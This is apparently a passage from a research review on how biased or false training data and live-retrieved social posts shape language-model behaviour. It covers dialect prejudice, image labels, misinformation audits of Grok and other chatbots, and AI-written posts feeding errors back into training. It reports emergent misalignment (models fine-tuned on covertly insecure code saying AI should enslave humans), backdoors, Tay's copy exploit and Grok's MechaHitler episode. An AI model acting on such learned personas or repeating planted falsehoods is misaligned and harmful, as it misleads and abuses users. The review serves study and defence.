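*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the size comparison with newer models. It tested two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a passage in a German dialect and the same passage in standard German, then assigned adjectives such as "uneducated" or jobs such as farm work to one of the two writers. The passages came from Wikipedia, so the study is better evidence about dialect than about social media posts.

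| Test | How the model learns of the dialect | Larger model more biased, out of significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing adjectives | From the writing | 18 of 20 |
| Choosing adjectives | From a label | 14 of 19 |
| Making decisions | From the writing | 22 of 22 |
| Making decisions | From a label | 17 of 18 |

The study measured every model after post-training and did not separately measure how well each one understood the dialects. A small model that can't read Low German has little to base a stereotype on, so the larger models might look more biased partly because they understood more, as in the calculation with a and b above. But the larger model was still usually more biased with labels such as "writes in standard German", where comprehension should be less of a problem. A real increase in bias with size is therefore the more likely explanation.

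Bui and colleagues also tested whether untidy text alone could explain the bias. They scrambled letters and words in the standard passages, and for every trait except friendliness the models were more biased against the dialect than against the scrambled text.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran the retest closest to Hofmann's. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, they gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When given one tweet at a time, all three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. When both versions were presented together, the gaps in DeepSeek's ratings grew by 52% on average. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants would also be having it compare them side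 by side.

The prejudice has persisted through several rounds of post-training methods, but this study doesn't show that it grows with size, because the three models come from different families. Part of the gap may also come from editing, since the study compares spontaneous tweets with standard versions written by paid workers. But Hofmann and colleagues found separate effects for individual features of the dialect, such as "he be", which editing wouldn't explain so easily.

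The evidence that overt prejudice falls with size has weakened. Labelling the dialects made bias worse in most of Bui's tests, and for two of the three models in Kondapally's side-by-side test. Both papers present this as a contradiction of Hofmann's result, but their prompts named a dialect, whereas Hofmann's named a racial group, and developers have worked much harder to reduce prejudice about race. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges Hofmann's result more directly, because it asked about African Americans by name and found unfavourable associations in every model it tested.

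### Hateful captions and racial labels in image models

Research on image models has mostly examined the effect of increasing the size of the dataset. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two public collections of captioned web images, one with about 400 million image-caption pairs and the other with about 2 billion. A hate-speech classifier flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% of 12.8 million from the larger.

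The paper describes this as a rise of nearly 12%. That figure is a cautious minimum because it measures the gap from the top of the lower confidence interval to the bottom of the higher one, (0.341 − 0.304)/0.304. The central estimates differ by about 15%. Hateful captions went from about 3.0 per thousand to 3.4.

Size may not be the reason the larger collection had a higher share of abuse. Its makers also loosened their filter, lowering the minimum image-to-caption match score from 0.30 to 0.28. The researchers acknowledge this and also suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of the web. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume a bigger crawl will have the same share of abuse as a smaller one.

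*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested 14 models trained on the two collections. The models matched photographs of faces to labels that included "human being" and "criminal". Among the larger models, training on the bigger collection instead of the smaller one raised the probability of labelling a Black man a criminal by 65%, and a Latino man by 69%. Among the smaller models, training on the bigger collection lowered those probabilities by 20% and 47%.

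In its press release, the Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, said only that "criminal" labels increase as datasets grow. The difference between larger and smaller models is more useful here because it suggests that a model needs enough capacity to learn an association from a bigger dataset, which would also fit the language results. But the bigger dataset had the looser filter, so size and quality changed together.

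Other work on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, emphasizes the choice of data more. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured bias in 131 CLIP models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters. The training dataset predicted bias better than any other factor they examined, and the model's design hardly mattered. Datasets filtered to raise test scores tended to produce more biased models. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on larger datasets had biases in judging faces that were structured more like people's.

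Careful selection of training data can prevent some of the worst labels. Models in *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of filtering image data, gave human faces at most a 0.1% probability of being non-human, though this may be partly because faces in their training images were blurred. A low rate of one offensive label also doesn't mean a model is free of subtler bias, since Ghate's study found that filters tuned for test scores were associated with more bias.

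### When narrow bad data has broad effects

The misconceptions and stereotypes a model learns resemble its training text, but in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that training can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did.

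Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to matter more than the faulty code. One explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and the examples make it more likely to act like a malicious one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers supported this explanation by tracing much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters.

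More capable models may be more prone to emergent misalignment, but the evidence is mixed. In Betley's experiments, the effect was much weaker in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o, but these commercial models have undisclosed differences, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code. They produced the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters. In the worst cases, 40% of answers were misaligned. So a model doesn't have to be large to show the effect, and the choice of bad examples can matter at least as much as size.

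It is uncertain whether ordinary offensive posts would do the same. A rude post in a pretraining corpus isn't an example of how an assistant should treat a user, and it is mixed with millions of harmless texts, whereas Betley's model was trained only on bad examples. In the closest experiments on posts, the 4chan study by Li, Chen and colleagues found more toxic writing, and the Brain Rot study found more compliance with harmful requests, though ordinary web text raised compliance too. Neither used Betley's questions. Post-training on conversations where users rewarded harmful advice is probably more dangerous, because those conversations show an assistant behaving badly.

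### Online talk about AI

People also post a lot about AI, often predicting that it will deceive or destroy them. A model trained on those posts learns what people expect an AI to do, and may act that way when its prompt identifies it as an AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

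This is good evidence of causation, since the researchers controlled the text. But they added synthetic documents in amounts they chose, whereas a real archive of posts mixes gloomy predictions with jokes, product reviews and homework questions. They also used only one model size. A larger model might be more influenced by such descriptions, or it might be better at distinguishing a story about AI from an instruction to itself.

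The result also complicates filtering. A developer that deleted every post about dangerous AI would remove useful discussion of how AI fails. Adding good examples produced the larger improvement, and it is easier than finding and judging every bad one.

### Does post-training repair errors or hide them?

Post-training has repaired an error if the error also disappears in situations unlike the training examples. If it disappears only on questions that resemble them, the model has learned to recognise that kind of question. This seems to be what happened with GPT-3.5, which gives polite answers about African Americans but reacts to their dialect as it did before.

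Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove dialect bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give the African American English version of each tweet the same scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap in scores shrank on about half of the twelve traits. When it saw both versions side by side, the gap shrank on four and grew on eight. The training examples had all shown one tweet at a time, so even a small change in format undid much of the benefit.

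Post-training can also add to the problem. Developers often train the main model using a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and were on average 4% less accurate on it. A main model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect. That may be one reason the three models in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used the dialect's grammar less than people do, although gaps in their pretraining data would have the same effect.

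Broader training has worked better in some cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting, the models' own misconduct then fell almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI also helped. When the researchers instead trained on cases resembling the test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not.

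Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In its *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Both accounts could be true if the outcome depends on the kind of training. Neither covers dialect or popular myths, so applying them to errors learned from posts is an extrapolation.

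Some broad effects are easy to reverse once a developer notices them. In OpenAI's persona study, a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour after emergent misalignment. A developer is less likely to notice a prejudice that appears only when the user writes in a certain dialect. To catch it, the developer should test the model before and after post-training with questions in formats and dialects that the training examples left out, and compare the results.

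### Direction by type of error

The table combines these results with those on noise, updates and planted text from earlier stages of the work.

| Error | Direction as models get larger | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the training text | Does less harm to overall loss | Fairly strong for artificial noise; untested on posts |
| Exact copies of some documents | More harm to loss | Limited; one study, up to 344 million parameters |
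| Out-of-date knowledge | About the same | Limited; small models from 2021 |
| Damage from updating on viral posts | Persists, possibly smaller | Weak; the 70-billion-parameter test had no control group |
| Popular misconceptions, before post-training | More false answers, but a similar share of the informative ones | Good for models up to 2021; little on current ones |
| Popular misconceptions, after post-training | Slow improvement | Moderate; few model sizes |
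| Covert prejudice against a dialect | Grows | Moderate; clean comparison up to 3 billion parameters, less controlled support up to 72 billion |
| Overt racial prejudice | Fell in Hofmann's study | Weak; later results conflict |
| "Criminal" labels for Black and Latino men as image data grows | Up in larger models, down in smaller ones | Weak; the filter changed along with the dataset |
| Planted backdoors | A similar number of documents works, so a smaller share is enough | Fairly strong up to 13 billion parameters, before post-training |
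| Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples | Unclear; stronger in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini, but present in tiny models | Strong that it happens, weak on size |
| Effects of online talk about AI | Unknown | Good evidence of cause at one size |

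## Giving a chatbot access to live posts

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that was designed to talk like a young American. Within a day, users had it praising Hitler and insulting women, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter as people chatted with it, but some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would copy whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". The company blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it didn't describe in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it had only copied.

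Conversations and searches don't change a current chatbot's parameters, so users can't retrain it in an afternoon. But it can repeat what is in its input, as Tay did, and a search tool adds posts to that input without anyone sending them.

### From a question to an answer

In live retrieval, the Eastmere rumour could get through at several points between the question and the answer.

The model first turns the question into search terms. Someone who asks "Why is there lead in Eastmere's water?" has already assumed that there is lead, and a search for "Eastmere water lead" will match the posts that make the claim but miss the resident who wrote "mine tastes fine". The search tool then collects matching posts and ranks them, perhaps by relevance and date. If it also counts likes, forty thousand of them could put the rumour first. The system adds the highest-ranked posts to the model's input,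 which may include the text of a post but not the fact that the account is a week old. Finally, the model writes its answer, and it can easily change "one account claims" to "tests found".

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for 14 days in February 2026 to find out where such systems fail. The researchers asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about same-day BBC reporting. Grok 4 got 95.0% right and GPT-5 got 85.0%. When the researchers switched search off, scores fell to between 51% and 61%. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or nothing relevant. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer.

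A simple formula shows what this means for improving a chatbot:

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times a + (1 - r) \times g$$

Here r is how often the search finds a page with the right answer, a is the model's accuracy when it has that page, and g is its accuracy when it doesn't. If r is 0.90, a is 0.98 and g is 0.50, the chatbot answers 93.2% of questions correctly. Failed searches cause 5.0 of the 6.8 percentage points of error, or 74%, which is close to what Suzgun and colleagues measured. If the model always answered correctly when it had the right page, the score would rise to 95%, while a perfect search would raise it to 98%.

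The BBC is a favourable case because search engines index it well and its articles are edited. A search of X can return posts that are on the right subject but false. Multiple-choice questions also raise the chatbots' scores, which dropped by 16 to 17 points on average in a smaller test without answer options.

The wording of the question mattered even more. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. People who have just read a rumour will often ask about it as if it were true.

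### Why the first posts are the least reliable

A rumour takes a minute to write but may take days to check. If someone posts that there is lead in Eastmere's water, the water company has to collect samples and send them to a laboratory. Until the results come back, a search returns the rumour, copies of it, and posts asking whether it's true. No ranking method can find a page that settles the question, because that page doesn't exist yet.

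Copies make this worse if a model counts them as separate evidence. Suppose claims of this kind are true 5% of the time, and a post making the claim is twice as likely to appear if it's true as if it's false. One such post raises the probability to about 10%. Five independent posts would raise it much further:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 2^5 = 1.68 \qquad \frac{1.68}{1 + 1.68} = 0.63$$

If four of the five posts only copied the first, the probability is still about 10%, and a model that answers as though it were 63% is wrongly treating the copies as independent evidence. This mistake is especially likely with live search, because nearly everything it finds in the first hours may come from one account.

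During the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, posts claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly to Iran. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a report from the news-rating company NewsGuard, traced the claim to screenshots of routes flown by Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline. Both the airline and the tracking site said that no Cargolux planes had entered Iranian airspace. By then, *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had run the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of eleven chatbots repeated it as fact, and Grok's and Perplexity's X accounts had also endorsed it.

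The chatbots couldn't ring the airline. They depended on somebody else doing so and publishing the result where a search would find it.

### What went wrong with Grok

Grok's mistakes are unusually visible because it answers people publicly on X. They have different causes, which news reports have tended not to distinguish.

The retrieved posts were enough to cause an error in April 2024, when Grok wrote a headline on X accusing the basketball player Klay Thompson of vandalising houses with bricks. Fans had been joking that he was "throwing bricks", which is slang for missing shots. The posts weren't false, but Grok took the joke literally, and because many people were making it at once, they looked like witnesses to a real event.

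The election errors of that summer are harder to explain. After Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok told users that it was too late to change the names on the ballot in nine states. The deadlines had not passed, and Grok kept giving the wrong answer for more than a week. AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024) reported that five US states sent Elon Musk an open letter about the errors in August. Grok's training text can't have covered Biden's withdrawal, so it probably drew on posts about the deadlines, but it might also have combined the news with outdated information from training. xAI didn't publish the search results that would settle this. X later had Grok direct people to the official website Vote.gov when they asked about the election.

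In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. xAI said the cause was an unauthorised change to the instructions that Grok receives with every question. Retrieved posts would be a poor explanation, since a search about baseball is unlikely to return posts about South African politics.

Both Grok's instructions and other people's posts played a part in its antisemitic posts of July 2025. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update, which was live for 16 hours, added instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok follow users' posts even when they expressed extremist views. The instruction to match tone would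 be harmless when answering a post about gardening, but with hateful posts it had roughly the same effect on Grok as "repeat after me" had on Tay.

xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault. That is only partly convincing. The instructions didn't mention Hitler, and a model with different training might have refused to follow them that far. To separate the causes, xAI could have run the same model on the same posts with the old and new instructions, then repeated the test with another model. It didn't publish such a comparison.

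Later that week, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. When the software developer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found nothing in its instructions telling it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but, because xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then instructed Grok not to rely on their stated beliefs.

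If that account is right, the habit came mainly from training, and it affected answers by changing what Grok searched for. Even if every post by Musk was genuine and Grok read each one correctly, the answer would still have been skewed, because Grok had searched for one man's views. Checking the accuracy of the retrieved posts would not have caught this.

### Grok as a fact-checker

People now use Grok on a large scale to check posts, and it usually answers within seconds. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether something was true or correct. That was a 10% sample, so users made nearly half a million such requests in those two months.

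Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Unlike most fact-checking, it can therefore help people who doubt an accurate post and seldom find anyone confirming it. X's Community Notes system lets volunteers add corrections but doesn't display notes saying that a post is accurate. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample had a displayed note. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that attract notes.

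But Grok's verdicts are hard for readers to check. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

No single figure shows how often Grok's verdicts are right. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But both chatbots search the same web, so they can make the same mistakes. Wack and Warren also cite work by Renault and colleagues, in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the professionals agreed with each other on 59.3%. These similar rates don't show that Grok was as good as the professionals, because when experts disagree on about four posts in ten, agreement with one of them is a poor test of accuracy.

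Those samples mix all kinds of posts, and Grok seems to have done worse during attacks and wars. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, it misidentified a genuine video of a bystander disarming a gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It also credited the rescue to a man who appeared only in a fabricated story. Making Grok generally more sceptical wouldn't have fixed both errors, because it had rejected a real video as well as accepting a false story.

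ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images, but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Iranian service Factnameh. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* reported that during the war between Israel and Iran a year earlier, Grok was more consistent when it drew on Community Notes, though it still contradicted itself. In both conflicts, its better answers relied on checks that people had already made.

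### NewsGuard's audits

The longest series of measurements comes from NewsGuard. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard's analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and test the leading chatbots on each claim with three prompts. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates somebody trying to produce misinformation. Testing eleven chatbots this way produces 330 answers.

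The results drew most attention in September 2025, when NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared August 2025 with August 2024. The table adds two other months from summer 2025, including figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages where necessary.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim | False share of answers given |
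|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The share of prompts that produced a false claim almost doubled in a year, but chatbots had also stopped declining to answer and corrected more claims than before. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose much less, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that its broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly concluded that web access and fewer refusals had made chatbots more accurate on some prompts and worse on others.

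Ten claims is also a small sample. Asking eleven chatbots about the same rumour produces 33 answers but tests only one rumour. Suppose the failure rates for individual claims have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of ten claims then has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, and the difference between two audits has a standard error of 8.9 points. Two audits could differ by 17 points just because they used different claims, which is as large as the rise over the whole year and larger than the jump from July to August 2025.

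The scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each comes from thirty answers. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, from beSpacific, lists Perplexity at 46.67% and ChatGPT at 40%, a difference of two answers.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate at a little over 28% across eleven chatbots, so the audits don't show a steady rise. They also don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, since NewsGuard tests only false claims and a third of its prompts try to provoke a bad answer. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it supplies AI developers with data for guardrails. That doesn't make the recorded answers wrong, but it is a reason to want independent audits.

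A later test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used gentler prompts. Journalists and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. In July 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots with web access, including Grok. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the evidence accurately and reached the right conclusion.

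NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. Chatbots were less likely than a first page of search results to leave a false story completely unchallenged, but the AI summaries above those results were more likely to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the failed answers contained useful context. The comparison is still useful because someone who stops using a chatbot will probably use a search engine instead.

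### Websites written for chatbots

Some propagandists publish mainly so that chatbots will find their text. The best-known case is the Pravda network. According to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, this group of sites launched in April 2022 and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about ten thousand a day, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers at the American Sunlight Project call the tactic "LLM grooming". The articles may end up in training data, but a search tool can pick them up on the day they appear.

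NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gave a failure rate of 24%, which included refusals. Neither figure shows that the network's many articles caused the errors, because a chatbot might have found the same claim on a state broadcaster's site or in a post on X.

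The dispute is over whether volume matters or the network succeeds only where nobody else has written anything. Morgan Wack, one of the researchers who studied requests to Grok, has a working paper that supports the second view. He told NPR that AI tools give false information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Ten thousand extra articles on a subject that hundreds of newspapers have covered may never reach the top of the results, but a false story about one Ukrainian village or one town's water supply might have no competition.

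Among the answers NPR collected from Anthropic's Claude, the unsuccessful ones cited state-aligned sources more often than the successful ones. Poor sources may have misled the model, or the search may have found little else on those questions.

A case from the 2026 midterm elections shows that chatbots can reject a disinformation campaign even when it is doing well on social media. In late October, posts on X claimed that four former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for senator in Ohio, of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that a supposed report from a Cleveland television station was a fake with AI-generated audio. NewsGuard attributed the story to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. When the journalist Craig Unger asked Grok about the allegations, it called them fabricated and named Storm-1516 (*Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting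 Lies*, 2026).

Unger complains that X kept promoting the claim anyway. According to Grok, posts from four accounts spreading it had more than 3 million views, while two posts debunking it had about 5,000. Those counts are weak evidence because Grok supplied them itself. But his point holds, since X's ranking algorithm and Grok are separate systems, and a correct answer from Grok doesn't stop the algorithm from recommending the false posts. Grok corrected the story only for people who asked. The evidence also comes from one journalist's conversation, and Grok may have answered well because NewsGuard had already published its findings.

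### What a stronger model changes

A more capable model could plausibly handle bad search results better. It might detect that twenty posts share the same wording, or that a screenshot doesn't support its caption. In NPR's test, ChatGPT flagged that the signature count for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

To measure the effect of model size properly, a researcher would give small and large models from one family the same question and the same posts, some of them false. The live audits don't do that. Every chatbot in the study by Suzgun and colleagues used its own search system, so GPT-5's 16-point lead over the older and smaller GPT-4o mini could come from better searching or better reading. Google's two models don't suggest a simple benefit from size either. The lighter Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, although Flash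 also wrote the questions, which may have helped it.

*ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, is the nearest thing to a fixed test. It gave six models the same documents, with facts on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records altered by small or large amounts. Models that could answer correctly without the document switched to its wrong answer more than 60% of the time overall. They switched less often when the altered figure was absurd, and more often when they had low confidence in their original answer. Training data can't cover an event that happened this morning, so knowledge from training gives a model least protection on breaking news. The test used documents instead of posts, and its models are now more than two years old. Nobody appears to have run a version with social media posts across several sizes of a current model.

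Even if stronger models make fewer errors, the number of people they mislead could rise. As a rough guide,

$$\text{people misled} = \text{questions} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors believed}$$

If a chatbot is asked a million questions about news, gets 20% of them wrong, and users believe half of the wrong answers, it misleads 100,000 people. If its successor halves the error rate but is asked three million questions, and users believe 70% of its wrong answers, it misleads 210,000. Some of those people would have found the same falsehood through a search engine, so the true increase would be smaller.

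The first of those changes is under way. According to survey figures in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), about half of American adults use chatbots, and around 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong just before the November 2026 elections. It is less certain that people believe a stronger model's mistakes more readily. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people relied on a model's answer even when it was false, but showing a trend would require comparing weaker and stronger models. Still, users have less reason to check fluent answers that are usually right.

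### Safeguards and what they cost

A developer can rank established news outlets above anonymous accounts. This would have kept out many of the posts in these examples, but not the story about the Chinese plane, because News.com.au published it and NewsGuard itself gives that outlet a reliability score of 100 out of 100. Ranking by reputation also pushes down eyewitnesses who post first and small local outlets that the system doesn't recognise. In the BBC study, accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. A reputable source doesn't help if it covers the wrong details. It would be safer to rank evidence by how close it is to the event, and to count copies of one post as one source.

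Waiting to judge a new post gives people time to check it, but a chatbot may still repeat a false claim after a correction is published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about them. On X, 84.4% of the posts that people asked Grok about never received a Community Note. For those that did, the median note came half an hour after the request. That is a long time for someone deciding whether to leave a building, so in an emergency a chatbot could search official channels immediately and withhold only its verdict on unconfirmed posts.

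If a chatbot answers early, it can state how uncertain it is, but where it puts the warning matters. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A chatbot asked about Eastmere could start by saying that one account has made the claim and nobody has published a test result. However, if every answer has a warning, including answers about well-established facts, users may learn to ignore the warnings.

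Refusing to answer prevents false statements altogether, but it leaves people without corrections too. NewsGuard's figures allow a rough estimate of the trade. In August 2024, its prompts produced 51 corrections and 18 false claims per hundred, and a year later they produced 65 and 35. If a false answer does c times as much harm as a correction does good, the two years come out equal when

$$51 - 18c = 65 - 35c$$

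which gives a c of about 0.82. So anyone who thinks a false answer is at least as harmful as a correction is helpful should prefer the more cautious chatbots of 2024, at least on prompts like NewsGuard's. For ordinary questions, where false answers are much rarer, the same sum would favour answering. That argues for refusing only on narrow subjects where a mistake is costly and a better source exists, as X did when it sent people to Vote.gov. Grok refuses very little at present. It declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts in Wack and Warren's study for which they had its answer, and called another 20% mixed.

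None of these measures would have prevented the posts of July 2025, because the fault was in the chatbot's instructions. Before changing the instructions, a developer can run the chatbot with the old and new versions on a saved set of hateful, joking and false posts and compare the answers. This takes some computing time and delays the change by a few hours. Saving the search results behind each public answer would also help, because without them nobody outside the company can tell whether the next error came from the model, its instructions or a post.

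## Keeping AI-written posts and user reactions from feeding errors back

If the person who asked about Eastmere's water pastes a chatbot's wrong answer into a post on X, the next crawl may collect that post, and the next model may learn from it. Users' reactions can also pass on errors. If readers give alarming answers a thumbs up and the developer trains on those reactions, the next model will write more alarming answers. Errors are most likely to compound in these two loops, because one model's mistake becomes part of the next model's training.

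### When a loop makes an error grow

Compounding isn't automatic. Suppose 10% of what people post about Eastmere's water repeats the lead rumour. AI writes a share a of all posts on the subject, and each model repeats the rumour m times as often as the posts it learned from. If each new model trains only on the latest posts, the rumour's share s changes like this from one round to the next:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-a) \times 10\% + a \times m \times s_t$$

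As long as a × m is below 1, the share settles at

$$s = \frac{(1-a) \times 10\%}{1 - a \times m}$$

If models repeat the rumour as often as their training posts do, m is 1 and the rumour stays at 10% however much AI writes. If they repeat it a fifth more often, m is 1.2 and the rumour settles at 10.5% when AI writes a fifth of the posts, 12.5% when it writes half and 50% when it writes four-fifths. When a is above five-sixths, a × m is greater than 1 and the share rises until every AI-written post repeats the rumour.

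A loop can also shrink an error. If post-training halves the rate at which models repeat the rumour and AI writes half the posts, the rumour falls to 6.7%. The formula leaves out people who believe the AI-written posts and repeat them, which would also raise the share of human posts that repeat the rumour.

### How much AI writes

The most useful breakdown by platform comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports on about a million posts of more than 50 words that users of Pangram's browser extension came across in spring and early summer 2026. The detector classed 13.8% as AI-generated. The Decoder reproduces the shares by platform and length:

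| Platform | 50–250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

On Reddit, the detector classed 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion as AI-generated, while it classed 98.1% of replies as human. Training on replies therefore brings in much less AI text than training on opening posts.

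GPTZero, a rival company, put the overall share of AI-generated posts at 10% in February 2026 and 19% in July, with little change since, according to Hutchinson's *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (2026). But the February figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the July one also includes Facebook and YouTube, so some of the rise may come from the added platforms. GPTZero's figure for LinkedIn alone rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026).

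*More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (AdNews, 2026) reported that a third company, Originality.ai, put LinkedIn's AI-generated share at 81.2% for that same July. Originality.ai sampled 5,000 posts of at least 100 words on nine topics, whereas GPTZero counts the posts its extension's users happen to see. Longer posts explain some of the gap, but probably wouldn't double the figure. All three companies sell detectors, which gives them a reason to publish large numbers.

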